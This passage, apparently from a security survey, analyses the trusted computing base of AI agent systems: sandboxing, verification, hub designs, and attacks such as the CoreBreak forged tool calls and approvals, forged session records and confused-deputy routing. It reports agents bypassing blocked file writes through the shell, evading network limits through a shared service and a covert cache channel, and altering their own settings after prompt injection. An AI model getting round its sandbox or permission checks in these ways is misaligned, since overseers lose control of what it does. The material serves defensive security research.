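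OX Security proposed either a fixed list of commands or a setting that developers must switch on before the library accepts arbitrary ones. The setting would warn developers but wouldn't make the input safe. A list works only if it fixes the whole command. Flowise's list failed because it restricted the program's name but not its options. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes a similar mistake in code that installs software packages. The code checked package names against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs before putting them into a shell command.

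### CoreBreak

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, the founders of the company Stealth, presented a group of flaws they named CoreBreak. They had found ways to make agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel run tools without an authorised decision.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the affected software didn't check that the model had produced a tool call before running it. The software treated data as the model's decision if it was in the right format and arrived in the right place. The attacks needed different starting points.

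| Software | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | A login to the service | A tool call in the last message of a request | The server rejects tool calls written by the caller |
| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | A way to insert or change events in the session history | A forged approval for a sensitive tool | Version 2.5.0 compares the approval with the recorded call |
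| The same kit in resumable mode, which is off by default | A way to submit events as the user | A tool call inside a user's message | Version 2.5.0 rejects such calls |
| Vercel's AI SDK packages for Codex and OpenCode | Malicious code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | A request from any process whose command line contained the path of a trusted helper program | Each request needs a one-time authorisation that matches a call the model made |

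The Amazon flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, shows why a valid login isn't enough to authorize a tool call. Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent a refund tool and instructs the model to use it only for damaged goods. A logged-in customer could have put a refund call in the last message, and the dispatcher would have run it without invoking the model. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) notes that the attacker could reach only the tools connected to that agent, but in this example the refund tool would have been enough to take the money.

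Google's agent kit can hold a sensitive tool call until a person approves it, but a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 let attackers forge the approval. The kit didn't check that the approval matched the held call, or even that the tool belonged to the running agent. If a hub stores approvals in its history without these checks, sending the confirmation to the user's phone doesn't help, because an attacker can write an approval directly into the history.

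Vercel's two flaws scored only 6.3 each because the attacker first had to get code into the sandbox, perhaps in a software package the agent installed. Once inside, that code could use tools outside the sandbox to look up secrets or change a live website. Vercel had fixed a related flaw in June, after Anthropic's staff and Claude found that a client could forge approvals. It then introduced signed approvals, which developers have to switch on.

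A system prompt, a content filter or training against prompt injection has an effect only when the model runs, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection couldn't have stopped the attacks that bypassed it. A forged call is also more reliable than a prompt injection, whose success depends on chance.

All three companies released their fixes before the talk, but Amazon's covers only its managed service. The researchers say that service is built on the open-source Strands code, which in early August still skipped the model if the latest message contained a tool call. A developer had proposed removing this shortcut in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. Amazon instead publicly warned developers to build the message history themselves and not to let callers shape it. Strands applications that follow this advice are safe from this attack, but each developer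 has to know about it. It isn't clear from the public notices whether anyone used the flaws before the fixes.

### Forged session records

An agent on the user's own computer can also be attacked through its message history. Coding agents save a transcript of each session so that the user can resume it later. Li, Huang and colleagues inserted a forged record into the transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the sessions were resumed, each agent loaded the record as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. The agents ignored records in the wrong format but did not check where a record came from.

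Unlike a CoreBreak call, a forged user message still has to go through the model. Resuming a session also doesn't restore its earlier permission mode. The researchers used harmless text and didn't measure how often a model would follow a hostile message. They don't consider the behaviour an exploit in itself, because the attacker needs write access to the user's files, but coding agents often have that access. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so an attacker who hijacked one session could leave instructions in the user's name for the next.

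Such a record would also undermine defences that trust what the user typed, such as PerMIT. If PerMIT ran on an agent that restored its history from an unprotected file, it could treat forged text in that file as the user's own input.

Similar confusion can arise between agents. When a sub-agent finishes its work, the software returns its report to the main agent's model with a label naming the sender. Li, Huang and colleagues had a sub-agent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label and Gemini CLI enclosed the whole report in quotation marks, so the false label couldn't be mistaken for a real one in either program. In Codex CLI, the false label looked exactly like a real one. The test didn't establish whether this changed the main agent's behaviour.

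### Tying each call to a decision

Vercel's one-time authorisation is a narrow version of a more general idea. Santos-Grueiro's design places a gate, made of ordinary code, at the last point before a tool acts. The gate:

1. turns the proposed call into a standard description of the action
2. checks that each important field got its value from a source with the authority to set it
3. checks the effect of any content that the tool will interpret, such as a change to a program
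4. looks for a permission to perform this action now
5. uses up the permission and runs the action.

If the assistant emails the annual report through such a gate, text from the report could appear in the message but couldn't determine the recipient. The permission would cover one email, so replaying the call would fail. A forged call like those in CoreBreak should fail too, because no decision would have created a permission for it.

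In a test with 400 coding tasks, the agent completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through the gate. Some of the other 169 tasks would presumably have failed even without the gate. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that an authorised action is necessarily good.

The gate is secure only if its policy, its record of where each value came from, and the software that runs it can all be trusted. CoreBreak exploited missing checks in this kind of software. IsolateGPT's hub operator contains no language model, which protects it from prompt injection, but an attacker who found a missing check in its code could still send a file to the wrong spoke or run a tool in the user's name, even if the planner and every spoke behaved correctly.

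## Operating-system isolation beneath the agent

The hub can check only the messages that pass through it. If a malicious tool could read the hub's memory directly or open the annual report on the disk, no permission dialog would appear. The operating system must prevent both kinds of access.

A program can calculate on its own, but to open a file, start another program or use the network, it must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. Isolation methods either restrict the system calls a tool can make or give the tool a different kernel to handle them. Any component still shared across the isolation boundary belongs to the TCB if its failure alone could let a tool escape.

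### Processes and filters in IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues run the hub and each spoke as separate processes, meaning running programs with their own areas of memory. Google's Chrome browser separates websites in a similar way. However, processes started by the same user normally have the same rights to that user's files. Wu and colleagues therefore add several restrictions:

- A Linux feature called seccomp filters system calls. A process can make only those it needs, such as exiting or reading and writing the particular files and channels it has been given.
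- Another feature, setrlimit, caps the processor time and memory a process can use and the size of the files it creates.
- An app's network requests can go only to its own root domain. Quick Ride could contact any server under its own domain, but none of Metro Hail's.
- The user's permissions control what data an app sends out.

The domain rule works best when an attacker hijacks a legitimate tool, because the tool can't connect to the attacker's server. It does little against a malicious developer, who would want the data sent to the app's own domain anyway, so the user's permission is the only control in that case.

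The kernel alone enforces all of these restrictions except the permissions and the domain rule, and all the processes share it. A flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call could let a spoke escape. Wu and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the host system is trustworthy.

### Containers in ACE

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine. Linux creates this view with namespaces and divides up processor time, memory and disk access with cgroups, as *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) explains.

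ACE, the design by Li, Mallick and colleagues, runs each app in its own Docker container. A separate container runs the plan, which is a short program written by a language model. This container has no access to files and can't call any app itself. To fetch the annual report, it sends a request to a trusted program called the orchestrator, which:

1. starts a container for the drive app with only the privileges that app needs
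2. checks the input against the app's declared format and passes it on
3. stops the app if it runs too long or uses too many resources
4. checks the type of the result and returns it to the plan.

The app containers can't contact one another or the plan directly. Li, Mallick and colleagues restrict the plan's container mainly to limit damage from mistakes in the generated code, such as an attempt to overwrite system files. The app containers guard against malicious apps, but each app's developer declares which privileges it needs, so a dishonest developer could request more than the app needs.

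Containers on one machine share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, points out that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Li, Mallick and colleagues exclude container escapes from their scope, as well as side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing. IsolateGPT similarly assumes that the host is trustworthy.

A container isn't necessarily a stronger boundary than a process with filtered system calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of products that run AI-written code, found that one product's containers exposed all of Linux's 400-plus system calls. A spoke in IsolateGPT that is limited to a short list of permitted calls might expose less of the kernel to an attacker. Designers can also filter a container's system calls, but *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) notes that containers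 still share a kernel.

### A separate kernel for each tool

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the host. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. *AI Code Sandboxes* counted 84 system calls that gVisor could still make to the host, so code in the container can't reach most flaws in the host's kernel. gVisor slows down system calls and file access. It also doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, according to *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026).

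A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker is a common program for running microVMs, and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use microVMs. A tool that takes over the kernel inside its microVM still has to break the virtual machine monitor, the program that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. The host's kernel remains in the TCB because Firecracker relies on it for virtualization, but the tool can't call it directly.

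Separate physical machines don't share a kernel or processor, but they still share the network and any service that both can reach. GitLab, whose platform runs coding agents in sandboxes, warns that each service on an allowlist widens an agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections. OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared route of this kind, a package service.

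| Boundary | What the two sides share |
|---|---|
| Filtered processes | The host's kernel, and the user's rights where the filter doesn't remove them |
| Containers | The host's kernel and the software that starts the containers |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, behind a much smaller set of calls, and sometimes host files |
| MicroVMs | The physical machine, the host's kernel and the virtual machine monitor |
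| Separate hosts | The network, common services and whoever administers both machines |

*OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports tests in which agents communicated across isolation boundaries through shared infrastructure.

The table's order is only a rough ranking. *SideKernel* (2026), which proposes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs. But it does not rank microVMs against Seatbelt, Apple's policy-based sandbox, because which is stronger depends on the attacker.

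Startup time also matters. A Firecracker microVM starts in a few hundred milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs can add too much overhead for Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds, and aims to start a restricted process in under 10 milliseconds. The difference would hardly matter for IsolateGPT, because its models take much longer to run.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) recommends, but does not require, separating the sandbox's kernel from the host's. It does require limiting network destinations and blocking the agent from writing files outside its workspace or changing configuration files anywhere. NVIDIA chose these controls because they stop the most serious results of prompt injection. If network access is unrestricted, a hijacked agent can send files to any server without attacking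 the kernel.

GitLab's sandbox limits an agent's file and network access, but if the sandbox can't start, the agent's job runs without it by default, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead. Even then, GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image, because the image determines which sandbox program runs.

### The semantic gap

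Suppose the email tool sends the annual report twice, once to John and once to a stranger named in a hidden line of the report. Both times, the tool calls the kernel to open a connection to the mail provider and send encrypted data, which includes the recipient's address. Both connections go to the tool's own domain, so IsolateGPT's network rule permits both. Moving the tool to a microVM or another computer would not stop the second email.

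*AgentSight* (2025), which describes a monitoring tool for agents, uses the term "semantic gap" for the gap between what an agent is trying to do and its low-level actions. The source code of conventional software shows in advance what the software is meant to do. An agent gets its instructions in ordinary language while running, so examining its code beforehand can't establish which actions it will take.

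Zou and colleagues give further examples of attacks that operating-system isolation can't detect. An injected instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data that breaks no rule about system calls. When an agent saves text derived from a poisoned memory, the kernel handles it as an ordinary file write by an authorized program. They compare this isolation to a network filter that checks where traffic comes from and goes to but can't detect a database attack typed into a web form.

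Checking only the agent's tool calls leaves the opposite gap. The hub might approve a call to convert a document, but the tool could start another program that reads the user's login keys. Checking the call's fields would not detect this, but a file restriction in the kernel would block the read. Zou and colleagues therefore want checks at both levels. Their proposed AgentKernel would translate each approved tool call into limits on system calls, then monitor the tool and every process it starts.

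This would stop a tool from doing more than the hub authorised. It wouldn't be enough by itself if the hidden line in the report had misled the planner into requesting the second email, because the tool would then be doing only what the authorised call required. AgentKernel needs its data-origin labels to handle that case.

A more detailed network filter can narrow the gap. *Sandlock* can restrict web requests by type and path, so that a tool might fetch messages from a mail server but not send any. Distinguishing John from a stranger, however, requires reading the content of the request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could do this, but it would then be in the TCB for everything it reads.

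*Tracekit Box* uses a proxy to keep credentials away from the agent. The microVM holds only a placeholder, which the proxy on the host replaces with the real credential in requests to approved servers. A hijacked agent can still use the account through the proxy while it is running, so the stranger might get the report anyway.

### Protections missing inside three coding agents

*Ring-0 by Default*, published by Li, Huang and colleagues in October 2026, examines which operating-system protections exist within the agent itself, rather than beneath it. Ring 0 is the most privileged processor mode, which operating systems reserve for the kernel. The title is an analogy for an agent that takes every action with the user's full authority, whether the user or a downloaded file prompted it.

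One study took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Only 11 had a counterpart with essentially the same meaning, and 65 had none. Another 26 existed in a weaker form that relied on the model following instructions or on a check that could be bypassed by another route. The missing mechanisms included 9 of the 12 for files, 5 of the 6 for networking and all 6 for resource accounting.

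| Missing protection | What an operating system does | What happens in the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege separation | Gives untrusted programs less authority than the kernel | User requests, tool results and files can all lead to actions with the same authority |
| Restricted file view | Can show a program only part of the disk | The agent has no such view of its own |
| Quotas | Limits memory, processes and open files | Nothing limits these, or the tokens that the user pays for |
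| Transactions | Can undo a failed change as a whole | An interrupted task can leave some steps done and others not |
| Trustworthy audit | Keeps a log that the audited program can't alter | The agent writes its own record |
| Network policy | Applies one set of rules to every program | At most, individual tools check the destination |

Li, Huang and colleagues then tested 25 of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Their main finding about access control was that each check covered a single tool rather than the whole process. For example, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, but in all five runs with a real model and no attacker, the model wrote the file through the command line. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. Sub-agents also inherited their parent's permissions in all 45 runs, so delegating a small job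 didn't reduce the permissions it ran with.

These results depend partly on the agents' settings. The file check failed for all three agents in the mode that switches off permission prompts, but Codex CLI's default mode uses a kernel sandbox, which covers the command line. The tests used one model, without a person present, and 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on analysis alone. Two of the 25 tested mechanisms had seemed missing but turned out to exist in a weak form. Even if the untested verdicts are wrong about as often, more than half of the mechanisms would still be missing.

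Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in the four open-source agents they examined. All four enforce limits on file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. An attacker who takes over the input-processing code therefore has as much authority as the code that enforces those limits.

Li, Huang and colleagues judge that, of the common defences they list, only a host sandbox and two kinds of policy engine fully meet all three requirements for a reference monitor. Rating the sandbox as verifiable, one of those requirements, seems generous when it depends on a kernel as large as Linux. They also stress that a sandbox around the whole agent doesn't supply the protections missing inside it. If the email and drive tools run in one microVM, the user's other files are safer, but the email tool may still be able to read the drive's login token or change the agent's memory.

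IsolateGPT and ACE avoid much of this problem by putting boundaries between the tools, but the coordinator in each design still has it. IsolateGPT's hub runs in its own process, which the operating system restricts as a unit, so code that took control of that process would have the hub's access to the planner, the central memory and the channels to every spoke.

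## Adding up the size of the trusted base

Leaving aside the tools and the user, the membership test places seven parts of the example assistant in the TCB: the planner, tool metadata, memory, the permission store, the message layer, the dispatcher and the operating system. The test gives only a yes or no for each part, so we can't use it to compare the sizes of two designs' trusted bases. That comparison requires a measure of size, and the usual one, lines of code, works badly for agents.

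### What to count

| Measure | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | How many bugs to expect, and how much work an inspection would take | Behaviour that doesn't come from the code, such as a language model's |
| Interfaces | How many routes an attacker can try | How dangerous each route is |
| Privileges | How much harm a failure could do | How likely a failure is |
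| Outside parties whose text reaches a trusted part | How many people could attempt a prompt injection | How well the part resists it |

Engineers count lines of code because longer programs tend to have more bugs. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites estimates ranging from an average of 6 bugs per thousand lines to 0.5 for the best code. Even at the lower rate, the roughly 26 million lines in the Linux kernel at the time would contain about 13,000 bugs. Only some of those would be security flaws, but an attacker may need only one of them.

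A language model has no comparable figure. The program that runs a model can be quite short, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Nobody wrote those numbers to a specification, so nobody can check them against one. A model's behaviour can also change a lot while its size stays the same. For example, turning on reasoning mode made the Qwen3 models more vulnerable to poisoned tool descriptions.

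For a planner, it is more useful to count the outside parties whose text it reads. Suppose the user has 30 tools and a mailbox that anyone can write to. In a shared-context agent, the planner reads text from 30 developers and potentially from every stranger who has the user's address. IsolateGPT's planner doesn't read new emails before it plans, but it still reads all 30 tool descriptions and whatever older text is in memory. It is therefore more isolated than a shared-context planner, but far less isolated than the spokes.

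### Small programs on large foundations

Wu and colleagues wrote IsolateGPT in about 6,000 lines of code, mostly Python, and one careful person could read all of it. But that code runs on LangChain, an open-source framework for LLM applications, and stores its memory in a Redis database. It also depends on the Python interpreter and Ubuntu Linux, and in the evaluation the language model ran on OpenAI's servers. A flaw in any of these could send the annual report to the wrong person, so they all belong to the TCB. By the 2018 figure, the Linux kernel alone is more than 4,000 times the size of IsolateGPT.

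That ratio exaggerates the danger somewhat. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware that any given computer doesn't have, and IsolateGPT's filters block system calls that its processes don't need. Still, a line count like IsolateGPT's covers only the code the developers wrote, which is usually the smallest layer.

A line count can also fall without any gain in security. Nanobot, one of the four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines. The core does little more than call the model and execute its tool calls. Most other functions are implemented as tools, which use the same programming interface as third-party tools.

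Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on each agent. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, which has many more features, and 11 worked against NemoClaw. Seven worked against Nanobot and seven against the security-focused IronClaw, although one attack didn't apply to Nanobot and four didn't apply to IronClaw. A malicious add-on for Nanobot could download and run new code, read another add-on's private log and write to the agent's memory. Someone chatting with Nanobot could extract another user's data or make the agent message strangers.

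Nanobot stopped all five attacks on protected resources such as credentials and the agent's own files. Its small core may have contributed little to this result, because Pirch and colleagues had turned on a sandbox that is off by default.

Pirch and colleagues argue that moving a function out of the core improves security only if the function loses privileges and something checks its interactions with the core. Otherwise the function's complexity has moved but its authority hasn't changed. Suppose a hub's developers move the code that writes to memory into a separate tool. The hub's code gets shorter, but if the tool can overwrite any memory, it can still replace John's address, so it stays in the TCB. The researchers didn't test this argument by varying the size of one agent's core, but Nanobot's results fit it.

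### The chance that at least one part fails

If a security property needs every one of several parts to hold, each extra part adds a way to lose it. Let p_i be the chance that part i fails over some period, and assume that the failures are independent. The chance that every part holds is the product of the separate chances, so:

P(failure) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If each of the assistant's seven parts has an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13.2%. The 2% is invented for the example, and nobody has measured such a figure for a whole agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that work in a chain. If each agent is right 94.3% of the time, a chain of n agents is right 0.943ⁿ of the time, or about 66% for seven agents.

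The formula also shows why counting parts can mislead. Suppose the planner has a 20% chance of failing and the other six parts each have a 2% chance. The chance that at least one part fails is then about 29%. Removing one of the six lowers it to about 28%, while removing the planner lowers it to about 11%.

Real failures aren't independent. All seven parts may run on one host, where a flaw in the kernel can bring down the other six. Several parts may also use the same language model, so one piece of text can make them all fail. The chance of at least one failure would be 2% if all seven always had the same cause, and 14% if no two ever happened together. The formula's answer is near the top of that range. So when every part must hold, a shared cause doesn't make a breach more frequent than the formula suggests, but it makes the breach worse because the parts fail together.

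Sharing does far more damage to parts that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose a planner and a second model that checks its calls each miss 2% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, 0.04% of attacks get past both. If they are copies of one model and miss the same attacks, 2% get past both, fifty times as many.

Something similar can happen in AgentKernel, the agent operating system proposed by Zou and colleagues. Its four layers of defence all use the same labels for where data came from. If the identity layer wrongly accepts a sender, the next layer may assign too much trust to the message, and the last may give a tool too many permissions. Each layer rechecks what it receives, so an error has to get past several checks, but Zou and colleagues say the layers aren't fully independent.

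Attackers also don't act at random, and once they find a flaw they can exploit it every time. The formula is therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how often each will fail.

### What published designs declare

Some designers list the parts they trust. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines the TCB as the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that can acquire new skills and write their own tools. The table compares the trusted parts listed in these papers with two lists from designs already discussed.

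| Source | Inside the TCB | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Dehghantanha and Homayoun | Model weights and system prompt; sandboxes, brokers and format checkers for tools; storage and issuing of credentials; the index and store of private documents | User input, outside content, tool output |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Host operating system, isolation, policy, reference monitor; also data labels and the code that tracks them, if the design uses them | The model, most tools and their output |
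| Zhang | Runtime and set-up code, accepted modules, tool providers within their declared limits, Python interpreter, storage, host operating system, anyone who administers the database, the person who approves actions; also the desktop interface, if it is on | Model output, skills, code the agent writes, repository contents |
| Zou and colleagues | Central identity registry, local agent kernel, three adapters, enforcement code in the Linux kernel, cryptography, two LLM classifiers | The agent, its own model, application code |

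The design with the longest list of trusted components isn't necessarily the least secure. Zhang lists the interpreter, the database administrator and the approving human, and many other systems also depend on all three without listing them. Zou and colleagues admit that their TCB is large and that they haven't tried to minimise it. They leave the two classifiers out of their main list and add them only when discussing the design's limitations.

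Several of the listed parts could go:

- **The desktop interface in Agent libOS.** Leaving it off also removes the outside software packages it depends on.
- **The database administrator.** A signed copy of the log on another machine would expose any tampering with the records. The administrator might still be able to change stored permissions, so this works only for the property that the records are genuine.
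- **AgentKernel's LLM Validator**, which judges proposed actions. Zou and colleagues ask whether ordinary checks and enforcement in the Linux kernel could replace it. If those were strong enough, a mistake by the validator could no longer break the property by itself, so it would leave the TCB even if it kept running.
- **AgentKernel's single registry.** At present a thief who stole its signing key could forge any agent's identity. Zou and colleagues suggest that several parties could have to sign together.
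- **The model weights in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list.** The survey also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking. The more completely ordinary code checks that output, the less an attacker gains by tampering with the weights.

The approving human is harder to remove, because whoever can release the report to a new address is in the TCB for its secrecy.

Other designs declare a TCB of conventional code only. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* lists a parser, a policy engine, code that labels data and checks where it flows, adapters for tools, and an audit log. *Right to History* (2026) lists a kernel written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and the hardware under it. One of the kernel's five parts is an event log. A log belongs in the TCB if the system must guarantee that users can later prove what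 an agent did, which is the main aim of *Right to History*. If the system must guarantee only that no one but John receives the report, the log could fail completely without exposing the report, unless it holds a copy.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) also puts all language models and classifiers outside the TCB. However, it lets a classifier decide, for example, how sensitive a document is, and ordinary code then enforces that decision. If the classifier wrongly marks the annual report as public, the enforcement code will correctly release it. The classifier's failure alone is enough to expose the report, so the classifier is in the TCB under the membership test, even though the paper places it outside.

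### Evidence from small kernels

Every one of these designs needs an operating system, whether or not it lists one, but the system's privileged core can be much smaller than Linux. Linux is a monolithic kernel, so its drivers, file systems and network code all run with full privileges. A microkernel keeps only the most basic functions privileged and runs the rest as separate programs, each with limited rights. This meets the condition that Pirch and colleagues set, because the functions lose authority when they leave the core.

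Biggs and colleagues estimated how much this helps. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and asked what each would have done in a hypothetical microkernel-based system with all of Linux's functions. They considered the effect on a hypothetical bug-free application that needed a network connection, file storage and a display. Two of the researchers classified each vulnerability separately, and the third settled disagreements. Three vulnerabilities had too little public information to classify.

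| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share of the 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the microkernel is also formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but data can still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| No effect | 5 | 4% |

One of the eliminated flaws, in a Linux driver for wireless accessories, let an attacker crash the kernel and possibly run code with full privileges. On a microkernel, that attacker's code would have had only the driver's few rights. One of the five unaffected flaws was in a touchscreen driver that could rewrite the phone's start-up software, which would let an attacker take control before any kernel was running.

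Overall, 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but the larger uncertainty is that nobody had built the system they were judging. They also assumed that the application protects itself, for instance by encrypting its network traffic, which they concede most present applications don't do. Heiser is one of the creators of seL4, the verified microkernel they had in mind, so an independent classification would be welcome. The direction of the result is still convincing, because code with fewer rights can do less harm. However, the 38% is a concern for agents, because a compromised file service could still leak files, just as a compromised email tool can leak the report it is sending.

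Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the first proof of the kernel, then 8,500 lines of C, took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. A separate proof covers the machine code that the compiler produces, so the compiler is no longer part of the TCB.

Heiser says that verification takes the kernel out of the TCB too. In the terms used here, the kernel is still trusted, because its failure would still break isolation, but there is now very good reason to consider it trustworthy. The proof brings the kernel's p_i in the formula close to zero, but not all the way, because it assumes that the hardware, the boot code and a little hand-written assembly code are correct. The proof also covers only a single processor core and doesn't rule out leaks through timing.

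Verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on Heiser's blog microkerneldude, applied the same rule to code size and called verifying Linux "completely out of the question". Taken literally, the rule puts the effort for Linux at around 100 million person-years. Splitting a program into modules reduces the effort only if the modules don't depend much on one another. At best, ten equal modules would need a tenth of the effort.

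### Whether cheaper proofs change the argument

Those estimates assumed that people write the proofs. In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had used Claude to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after Claude fixed bugs it found. If a model can write the proofs, the old limit of about ten thousand lines no longer looks fixed, which weakens one traditional reason to keep a TCB small.

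The proofs cover narrower properties than seL4's, though. One of Anthropic's examples shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That rules out an important class of attacks. But the agent software in the CoreBreak attacks could have passed such a proof, because running a forged refund doesn't cause a memory error. A proof would have caught the missing check only if someone had specified that every tool call must come from an authorised decision.

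It also matters who checks the proofs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote verified checkers for solvers, which are programs that answer logic problems. They produced 44,653 lines for the proof system Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust across three checkers. Tests that the agents couldn't influence found serious mistakes after the agents' own checks had passed. One verified program could still print the wrong verdict because of a fault in the code that displayed the result. In another case, a check compared no files because the file names were wrong, but an agent noticed and reported that problem itself.

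Independent checks removed the agents' code, tests and reports from the trusted base. If a small, reliable program verifies a proof, people have to trust that program and the specification, but not the proof's author. They also have to understand the specification well enough to judge whether it describes what they want. Heiser points out that no proof can establish that it does, because people's expectations of a system are informal.

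Easier verification therefore weakens the case for keeping the code short much more than the case for limiting privileges or sources of text. IsolateGPT's hub operator would be a good candidate for a proof. Its specification could require the operator to pass on a file only after a matching approval, and only to the spoke that the approval covers. A person could check that requirement whether the code had 6,000 lines or 60,000. But the proof would still hold if the planner chose the wrong file and the user approved it without looking.

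## How a compromised hub harms every attached tool

A proof about the hub operator's code would guard against only one way of taking over a hub. An attacker might instead steer the hub's model with hostile text, copy the hub's credentials or change its settings, and each method gives the attacker different powers.

| What the attacker has | Routing | Memory | Credentials | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
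| A model steered by text | Picks the tools and fills in the fields, but each call still passes the dispatcher's checks | Reads what enters the context window and writes what the model may store | Uses them through tool calls, but normally can't copy them | A false answer, but genuine permission dialogs |
| Control of the code, through a software flaw | Runs any tool, with no model and no checks | Reads and changes all of it | Copies any that the program can read | False answers and false dialogs |
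| Copied credentials | Calls the services directly, from another computer | Reads it only if a credential opens the database | Keeps them until someone cancels them | Nothing unusual |
| Changed settings | Adds a tool, redirects calls or approves them in advance | Can connect the hub to a different store | Can direct them to the wrong server | Fewer dialogs, or none |

Steering the model often lets an attacker take over the hub's software too. Amp and Codex changed their own settings after a prompt injection steered the model. If one of the hub's tools can run commands on the same machine, a steered model can also start the attacker's program, which may then copy credentials or alter the hub's code.

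### What an attacker can reach

We can draw an agent system as a graph, with a point for each component and an arrow from one component to another if the first can make the second act. An attacker who takes over a component can reach every other component that the arrows lead to from there.

Let A_i be tool i's own authority, meaning everything it can read, change or trigger by itself. Let H_i be everything the hub will do in response to tool i's messages. With n tools, and ∪ meaning "combined with":

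Reach of spoke i = A_i ∪ H_i

Reach of the hub = A_1 ∪ A_2 ∪ … ∪ A_n

The hub also has the central memory and controls the answer on the user's screen.

A malicious drive tool can leak or alter the user's files no matter what the hub does. Whether it can also send email in the user's name depends on H_i. In IsolateGPT, H_i is fairly small, because a spoke can only request a named function and the user has to consent. If a planner reads tool output and acts on it, H_i may include almost everything the planner can do.

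A tool that gets the hub to act for it makes the hub a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Suppose the hub requests the annual report from the drive tool, and the tool replies that the file is locked and that an administrator needs the user's contact list by email to unlock it. The drive tool has no permission to send email, but the hub does, and its planner may send the list.

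The isolation between the spokes stays intact throughout this attack. The drive tool never touches the email tool's memory, files or network connection. The email tool receives a valid call from the hub, and nothing in the call shows that the drive tool prompted it. Isolation blocks forbidden connections, but it has to allow each tool's connection to the hub because the tools can't work without it.

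Checking each call against the hub's permissions doesn't solve this either. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, notes that an agent with permission to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and the hub can use all of them. Muruaga also proves that reach can't grow as authority passes down a chain of agents if every step narrows that authority, but the hub is at the top of the chain, so it has the largest reach of any agent in it.

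### Ten tools with one hub

Suppose a user has ten tools, each with a 5% chance of being malicious, and a malicious tool's output has a 20% chance of taking over the hub. These figures are only for illustration, and they assume that the events are independent. Each tool then has a 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% chance of bringing down the hub, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

and the attacker then has all ten tools at once. The table compares this with ten tools that can't affect one another.

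| | Isolated tools | Tools with a shared hub |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one tool is malicious | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chance of losing all ten | About 1 in 10 trillion | 9.6% |
| Average number of tools lost | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The hub turns some small failures into the loss of every tool, though it doesn't change the chance that something goes wrong. The average number of tools lost also grows faster than the number of tools attached, because each new tool gives attackers another way into the hub and is itself lost if the hub is compromised. With 30 tools, the chance that the hub is compromised is 26%, and an average of 8.7 tools are lost, compared with 1.5 when the tools are isolated.

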